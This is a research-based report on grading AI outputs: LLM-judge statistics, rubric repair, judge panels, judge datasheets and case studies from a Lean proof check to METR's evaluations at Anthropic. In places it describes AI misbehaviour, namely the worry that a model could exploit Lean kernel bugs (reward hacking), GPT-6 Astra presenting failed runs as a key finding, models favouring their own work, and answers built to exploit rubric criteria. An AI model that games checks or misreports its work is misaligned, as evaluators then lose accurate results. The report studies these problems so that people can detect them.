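A developer can't approve every model with a rejection rate below 11.5 percent, because the 0.70 and the 0.05 are estimates. Feng, Shen and colleagues therefore lower the threshold so that the chance of approving a model whose true failure rate is over the limit is no higher than a chosen level, such as 5 percent. With 10,000 judged outputs and the same 200 expert labels, their formula gives a threshold of about 8.1 percent. A model with a true failure rate of 5 percent, half the limit, would then have only about an even chance of approval.

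If the judge's error rates were known exactly, the threshold would be about 11 percent, and models with failure rates up to about 9 percent would usually pass. Feng, Shen and colleagues call the loss from estimating these rates the "Oracle Gap". More expert labels narrow this gap, but grading more outputs with the judge hardly helps. If the judge is poor enough, a developer does better by ignoring it and testing the model only on the expert-labelled cases.

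Error rates can also help improve a rubric. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly passes and wrongly fails each line of a checklist, so a team can see which lines to rewrite. An overall reliability figure can't show this, because it leaves out the direction of the errors.

### Repairing rubrics with preference data

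*PReMISE*, a method from Amazon, starts from preference data, which consists of pairs of answers labeled with the one a rater preferred. For each pair, a language model lists 5 to 15 ways the answers differ and scores both answers on each. The method then merges thousands of these differences into about 20 criteria that can apply to many questions.

Some criteria distinguish between answers but don't predict which one raters prefer. For example, the answers in many pairs differ in length, but the longer one may win only about half the time. The first repair is to keep only criteria on which the preferred answer usually scores higher. With the resulting rubrics, LLM judges picked the preferred answer in 68.6 percent of new pairs, up from 65.0 percent.

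The second repair makes the rubric harder to exploit, much as Rubric Armor does. One model writes answers that should score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose, and another checks them without knowing their scores. An editing model then changes the criterion, for example by stating what not to reward or by capping the score. The attack success rate fell from 46.4 to 36.0 percent, while the judges' alpha fell only from 0.531 to 0.519.

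Each repair mostly fixed only its own problem. When criteria were selected by preference, attacks still succeeded 43.2 percent of the time, and the rubrics that were harder to exploit predicted preferences no better than before (64.9 percent). Agreement among judges was a poor predictor of how easily a rubric could be exploited. The method whose rubrics were hardest to exploit had the lowest agreement of those tested (alpha 0.319).

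*PReMISE* derived its criteria from 1,000 choices in each of four preference datasets. In one of them, UltraFeedback, an AI model made the choices. The choices need not come from specialists, and a rubric built from them reflects the preferences of whoever made them. The method isn't meant for rules that should override preferences, such as a ban on dangerous advice. The attack figures also depend on a model to classify what counts as an exploit. A majority of three human reviewers confirmed 72.7 percent of the model's findings.

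### Weighting several judges

A developer with several judges and few human labels could simply average the judges' scores, but a poor judge would then count as much as a good one. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, estimates how far to trust each judge from the scores alone. The method assumes that every answer has a hidden quality and that each judge responds to it as follows:

probability of a score of at least k = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × quality − b_k))

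Here a is the judge's sensitivity, or how closely its scores follow the hidden quality, and the thresholds b_k show how lenient or strict the judge is with each score. A judge's influence on the final result grows with roughly the square of a, so a judge that is twice as sensitive counts about four times as much.

An older method, Dawid–Skene, estimates a full table of errors for each judge. With five judges and a five-point scale, it has to estimate 125 numbers, while AGORA estimates 25. The difference matters when there are few answers to learn from. On sets of 50 news summaries, AGORA's scores had a rank correlation of 0.550 with human ratings, compared with 0.529 for Dawid–Skene and 0.526 for a plain average. The correlations for AGORA and the plain average were 0.696 and 0.668 in dialogue, and 0.409 and 0.402 in translation.

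These gains are small, and a single good judge could match them. On the full set of 1,600 summaries, AGORA's main panel of five reached 0.556, while gemma-4-31B, an open model outside the panel, reached 0.566 alone. A panel of the five best judges beat gemma-4-31B, but Ahn needed human ratings to identify those judges. Using a few expert labels to choose judges may therefore help as much as finding a better way to weight them.

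A more basic weakness of learning trust from the judges' scores alone is that most of the judges may share a bias. If four out of five favour long answers, the method can treat length as quality and give the least weight to the one judge that doesn't. In Ahn's tests, the weights broadly followed how well each judge agreed with people (correlations of 0.65 to 0.82), but checking this required human ratings too. Ahn does not offer the method as a replacement for human judgment in high-stakes decisions.

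For panels that do learn from expert labels, *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) treats the labels as a limited supply, because each added judge uses up cases that the developer needs to fit and check the panel. Adding a judge is worthwhile only if there are enough labels to show what it contributes.

### Judges that gather evidence before ruling

Calibration can't help a judge that lacks the facts it needs. A program may depend on files that the judge can't see, and a recommended dose may depend on guidance that has changed since the judge's training. A survey by You and colleagues covers judges that look for such evidence before giving a verdict, for example by running code, searching the web, inspecting the files that an AI agent has changed, or using a theorem prover. Such a judge could check the bicarbonate answer against current advice on how fast to correct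 severe acidosis.

The results so far are mixed. You et al. compared five evidence-gathering or multi-step judges with three reward models that reason without outside checks. On RM-Bench, a set of paired answers, the best of the five judges scored 83.7 percent and the best reward model scored 73.9 percent. The other four judges scored between 50.2 and 66.9 percent, below all three reward models. On JudgeBench, which tests harder questions of correctness, the best reward model scored slightly higher, 67.7 percent to 66.7 percent.

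The systems used different underlying models, so the scores don't isolate the effect of gathering evidence. Benchmarks with fixed pairs of answers are also a poor test of that effect, because the judge can often decide from the text alone. A fairer test would use cases where the decision depends on a fact that isn't in the answer.

A judge that gathers evidence may also check an unimportant claim, find a weak source or misread a result. Each step takes time and money, which makes such judges hard to use as a reward in training. Developers still need experts to decide which sources are authoritative and whether the evidence applies to the case, since general guidance on acidosis may not suit a particular patient.

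### Documenting a judge like a measuring instrument

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) proposes a datasheet covering five properties of LLM judges that compare answers. It is similar to a light sensor's datasheet, which states the size of the sensor's "dark current", the faint signal it gives even in complete darkness.

| Property | What the test measures |
|---|---|
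| Dark current | How often the judge prefers one of two identical or empty answers |
| Position preference | How often it picks the same position in both orders when two answers are equally good |
| Response to surface differences | How often it picks the same answer in both orders when two answers are equally good |
| Sensitivity | How often it picks the answer that meets more of the requirements |
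| Tie criterion | How often it declares a tie under a given instruction |

To measure sensitivity, the researchers wrote ten tasks with five requirements each, then built answers that met the first requirement, the first two, and so on. They tested three small open models. Llama-3.1-8B had a high dark current, meaning it often preferred one of two identical answers, and it often chose by position. Qwen2.5-14B did not have this problem with identical answers, but it often preferred one of two different answers that were equally good. Qwen2.5-32B did well on both tests.

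The criterion for a tie is partly the developer's choice. In a later version of the work, Qwen2.5-32B judged 102 pairs of real answers in both orders, first with a neutral instruction and then with one to pick a winner only if it had a material advantage. Of the 204 judgments, wrong choices fell from 35 to 16, but right choices also fell, from 168 to 120, and ties rose from 1 to 67. Someone screening medical answers might accept that tradeoff and send the ties to a doctor, but a developer who has to choose the better of two answers might not.

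A judge can also do well on average but poorly on one kind of task. In a larger test with the strict instruction, another Qwen model's verdicts matched the benchmark's labels 80 percent of the time overall, but only 38 percent of the time on tasks that tested following precise instructions. A datasheet is therefore most useful when it covers the kind of task the judge will grade.

A developer can test dark current without experts, because identical answers are equally good. Testing sensitivity requires someone to decide which requirements matter. None of the five properties measures whether the judge's standard is right, so the developer still needs expert labels to check that.

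In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) add 45 questions about matters that such tests leave out. They ask people who use a judge to state who the evaluation is for, whose values the criteria express, and whether anyone changed the criteria after tuning the judge. They also ask for the judge's version and the date of use, so a reader can check whether the published error rates are for the version that produced the scores.

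## Cases of grading in use, from proof checkers to resident evaluators

Mathematicians, AI companies and outside evaluators already act on the verdicts of graders that range from almost entirely rule-bound to almost free of rules. A single case can show that a way of grading is possible or reveal a way it can fail, but it can't show how often it works or fails.

### A proof that programs can check

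On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came out of work with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that every zero of the zeta function has a real part of one half, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step.

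*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), which certified the proof a day later, gives four grounds: the formal statement of the hypothesis is correct, the code compiles, the theorem it proves is that same statement, and the proof is valid. Programs can check the last three, but people have to check the first, because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement but not that the statement means what mathematicians intend. The statement would be false if its writer had forgotten to exclude the trivial zeros, and if it covered only some of the other zeros, a valid proof of it would leave the hypothesis open.

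In this case the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in number theory and in Lean had vetted it. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled, that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a separately written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose AI had worked on the proof. This would be a serious weakness if readers had to trust Sutherland's results, but dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same file.

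Even this grader may have flaws that an AI could exploit. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people soon found several in Lean's kernel, the small program that every proof has to pass. Some wondered whether an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, which would be reward hacking. Breitner had seen no AI try this without being told to. The remedy was a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof, given the usual assumptions of set theory. Con-leche and several other checkers accepted Alpöge's proof.

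The case suited fixed rules unusually well. Experts had agreed on the statement before anyone had a proof, so nobody could adjust it to fit the result. The certificate covers only correctness. The Lean and Mathlib communities still look forward to work that explains the proof's new ideas, and no checker can grade how well a proof explains its ideas.

### An answer key with mistakes in it

An answer key is nearly as strict as a proof checker, but it relies on someone having solved the problem correctly. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested models on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, got the right final answer on 49. Several of its answers were marked wrong until it turned out that the model had found errors in the human solutions.

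Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 4 of 50 questions. A model that answers 25 questions correctly, including 2 of those 4, loses 27 marks, only 2 of them unfairly. A model that answers 49 correctly, including all 4, loses 5 marks, and 4 of those are due to mistakes in the key.

Reviewing the marks helps, but a review that covers only the answers marked wrong can only raise a score. If the model and the answer key's author made the same error, the answer is marked right and nobody looks at it again. A fairer review would also rework a random sample of the answers marked right.

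Faulty tests also occur outside physics. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarize eight reviews of AI benchmarks by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Epoch verified one benchmark, judged three to be flawed, and couldn't reach a verdict on the other four because outsiders had too little information to check them properly. The reviewers may not have picked typical benchmarks, so these figures are weak evidence about benchmarks in general. But errors in an answer key may go uncorrected for a long time if nobody can inspect it.

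### Contested terms in a rubric for political bias

To detect political bias in ChatGPT, OpenAI uses an LLM judge that applies a detailed rubric. The judge flags faults such as expressing personal political opinions, covering an issue one-sidedly or dismissing the user's viewpoint, then gives a bias score. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) object in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that key terms in the rubric, such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", mean different things in different political traditions. The judge has to adopt one meaning, and the score doesn't show that others were possible.

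Suppose a user asks whether human activity is warming the climate, and the answer gives sceptics one sentence. The answer fails if appropriate coverage means equal space for each side, but it may pass if appropriate coverage means space in proportion to the evidence. Defining the term would settle which meaning applies, but even under the second definition, someone would still have to decide whether one sentence is too much or too little.

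Gur-Arieh and colleagues think agreement among judges might be worse than disagreement, because it would make one reading look like the only reasonable one. This goes further than the worry about shared bias, because there may be several defensible standards rather than a single true score that biased judges miss.

Their argument is conceptual. They did not run OpenAI's judge or show that any particular score was wrong, and they accept that a model often has to settle on one interpretation to be useful. They could make the criticism because OpenAI had published the rubric's terms. If the company had reported only that a judge found ChatGPT unbiased overall, critics would have had much less to dispute.

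They describe two better ways to handle such terms. In the first, a content-moderation method they credit to Dave Wilner, a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the case goes back to the people who write the policy. The model's inconsistency is then a useful warning, but a model that reads every paraphrase the same way won't reveal that a case is contested. The second, which they call more speculative, is to give the judge a set of settled examples and ask which of them a new case most resembles, as a common-law court does with precedents. In both methods, people still decide what the term should mean. Forum AI's expert panels made that decision in advance when they wrote their rules for neutrality.

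### Grading by hand at Epoch AI

Epoch also tests whether AI can do the work of Epoch's employees, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. A model's score is the share of rubric items it met, and the rubrics use the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. Only a score of 100 percent means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work.

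GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set too low a token budget, the limit on how much text they could produce, so 22 percent of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A judge checking whether the report stated a key finding could easily have passed it, because the error is clear only to a reader who knows to ask why the runs failed.

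In a second round in November, people again graded the work by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Hand grading may have picked up a difference the benchmarks miss, but there were so few tasks that a handful could also account for much of the gap.

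The models also preferred their own output to better human work. If Epoch had left the grading to them, the results would probably have overstated how close they were to replacing its staff. Better models may not solve this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models showed no less self-preference and sometimes more.

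Epoch's staff also had a stake in the results, because they were grading attempts to automate their own jobs. That could have made them strict, and the standard they applied is one organization's idea of good work. However, Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks that a model can already do keeps the test demanding but makes the average harder to interpret. If 11 tasks average 65 percent, keeping a twelfth with a perfect score would raise the average to 68. A model's average could therefore stay flat while it takes over more of the work.

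### Evaluators inside Anthropic

No rubric yet covers whether an AI company's internal models pose a catastrophic risk. Companies answer this question with a reasoned report, and they increasingly ask outsiders to judge the reasoning. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access like that of its employees. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see that information and publish their conclusions. They need expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong. They also need independence, so they shouldn't hold equity in the company.

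The terms of METR's reviews of Anthropic changed quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under the older arrangement. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication, though it made no redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that, under the new arrangement, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, but it can't veto a report.

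The first results show what judgment can add to a rule. Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The two findings are compatible, since an early warning should come before the danger. But a threshold does little to constrain a company if experts with extensive access can say only that its models have plausibly crossed it.

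Outsiders can't easily check METR's judgment either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to describe what was missing. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator could have read the same material differently.

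A few weeks before Anthropic's announcement, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. Auditors normally use settled methods to verify structured claims, and research on the risk of losing control of AI has neither. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, says in the EconoTimes report that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face has been in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

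Comparing forecasts with outcomes, the usual way to calibrate an expert, is of little use here. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance of a catastrophe this year at 1 percent and another at 10 percent. A year without a catastrophe favours the first evaluator by only 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. Having two teams independently assess the same confidential evidence and then publish how far their conclusions differed would be more informative. Anthropic already works with other evaluators, so this would be possible without releasing the evidence.

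### Rules and judgment in two companies' instructions to their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both had to decide how far their models should follow rules, and their reasons partly apply to graders. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why its models should behave in certain ways. It argues that models need to apply broad principles in new situations because people can't foresee every case when they write a rule. A narrow rule may also teach a model the wrong lesson. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that doesn't help the person, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping. Anthropic kept firm rules for some high-stakes behaviour, since rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable".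 It also tells its models to put human oversight first, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

OpenAI moved in the same direction in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). Under it, models should serve what people value within firm boundaries, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what that is. OpenAI also removed much of its detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need judgment when instructions don't cover a situation.

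Predictability and testability matter at least as much for a grader as for a model, since scores are comparable only if the standard stays the same. The concern about flawed values also applies to graders, because an LLM judge may share the flaws it is supposed to detect. This is a reason to have people check how a judge uses its discretion.

OpenAI argues that a model should use judgment where its instructions don't cover a case. This argument is weaker for a grader, which can often leave a hard case for an expert, whereas a model in conversation has to reply immediately. Leaving cases for an expert is harder during training, when thousands of answers need scores. The aim of serving the user applies only to the model being graded. A grader should apply the standard it was given and ignore any instructions in the answer it is grading.

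Anthropic's worry about narrow rules also concerns the model in training, which learns from the rubric even though the judge applying it normally does not. If a rubric gives points for recommending professional help in every emotional conversation, it can teach the model the lesson that Anthropic wants to avoid. The same criterion does less harm in a test whose scores aren't used in training.

A principle written for a model can also make a poor criterion for a judge. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which several LLM judges applied Anthropic's constitutional rules to the same scenarios. In 85 percent of the scenarios, the judges disagreed about what counts as humanity's benefit. He and colleagues would refine the rules until the disagreement disappears, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues see it as a sign that reasonable people differ. On either view, someone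 has to specify how to apply such a principle before scores based on it can mean much.

### How one team chose between experts and a judge

Published methods seldom show why a team chose its grader. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) report on a researcher's 12 weeks inside a university team in 2025. The team's three developers were building a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching, and the university's teaching consultants were the experts.

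The developers first drafted grading criteria from online best-practice guides, but found them too generic. One developer guessed that an LLM judge would be a six out of ten with the team's own criteria, and could reach nine if experts helped with them. The team therefore held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts. The experts clarified wording and scales and added context. Several struggled to remember that they were grading the criteria and not the chatbot. The experts also couldn't immediately see how changing a criterion affected the judge's scores, so they made only minor edits.

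The team then asked experts to grade the chatbot's conversations so that it could compare their marks with the judge's. The experts had to read each conversation in full, decide which criteria applied, give a rating and justify it. This was so tedious that the developers took over, thinking they now knew roughly how the experts would mark. They adjusted the judge's prompt until its rankings came closer to the experts' and their own, so the standard was partly the developers' idea of what an expert would say.

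Consistency remained a problem, as the technical lead found that the judge's scores might stay stable on fixed settings but could change if someone added to the prompt. The developers also doubted the importance of any criterion on which most scores were perfect, and looked for criteria that distinguished their chatbot from a standard GPT model. That makes sense for comparing two models, but it can discard essential criteria. For example, if both chatbots always protect an instructor's confidentiality, that criterion doesn't distinguish them, but a later version that failed it would be unacceptable.

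This was one small team at one university, and the observer belonged to it. Its experts trusted the institution and said they would have been less willing to help a commercial company, so a company might find expert time even harder to get. Jankowska's *When models judge models*, which draws on fieldwork in a university laboratory in Beijing, similarly describes how developers trying to work at larger scale come to treat human judgment as a bottleneck, and how that judgment moves into a hidden layer of the system. In the chatbot team, too, experts' choices remained mainly in the wording of the criteria that a judge applied.

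### Equal treatment, appeal, audit and cost

Some of the reasons that Porter found for rules, apart from accuracy, apply to AI grading too.

Equal treatment is the simplest kind of objectivity, and it matters when a grade decides someone's exam result or whether a platform removes their post. But the same criteria can fit some cases badly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe an online assistant from the US tax authority that asks taxpayers yes-or-no questions, such as whether an expense was "necessary". People with unusual circumstances have to answer the same questions, and some may learn later that they were never entitled to a deduction. Using an LLM judge doesn't guarantee equal treatment. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library for books depicting "sex acts", under a state law. It asked the same question about every book, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how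 borderline a book like the Bible is.

An appeal needs something specific to dispute and someone with the power to change the result. A rubric gives a candidate specific marks to dispute. An LLM judge can also write out its reasons, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that its interpretations usually have no identifiable author and no procedure for challenging them. An appeal was useful in the physics test, where people could check GPT-6 Astra's calculations independently of the answer key and corrected the key when the model proved right. Calculations can't settle whether an essay is shallow, so a writer who disputes that judgment depends more on having a second reader.

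To audit a grade, outsiders need to be able to repeat the grading. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun the Riemann proof through a checker of their choice, but readers of METR's assessment can't see most of the key evidence. Grading with a published rubric is easier to audit than METR's assessment but harder to audit than the proof check. However, publishing a rubric also means developers can train models to meet its criteria.

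Rules tend to take more work at the start and less for each case afterwards. Suppose experts need 20 hours to write and test a rubric, which a program can then apply with negligible effort. If an expert would otherwise need 15 minutes per answer, the rubric starts to save expert time after 80 answers. A developer who grades a million answers in training has little choice but to use rules, but someone judging a few dozen research reports, as Epoch did, may never save as much time as it takes to write a detailed rubric that a program could apply. The saving also shrinks whenever the models change enough that experts have to write new criteria or check the judge again.
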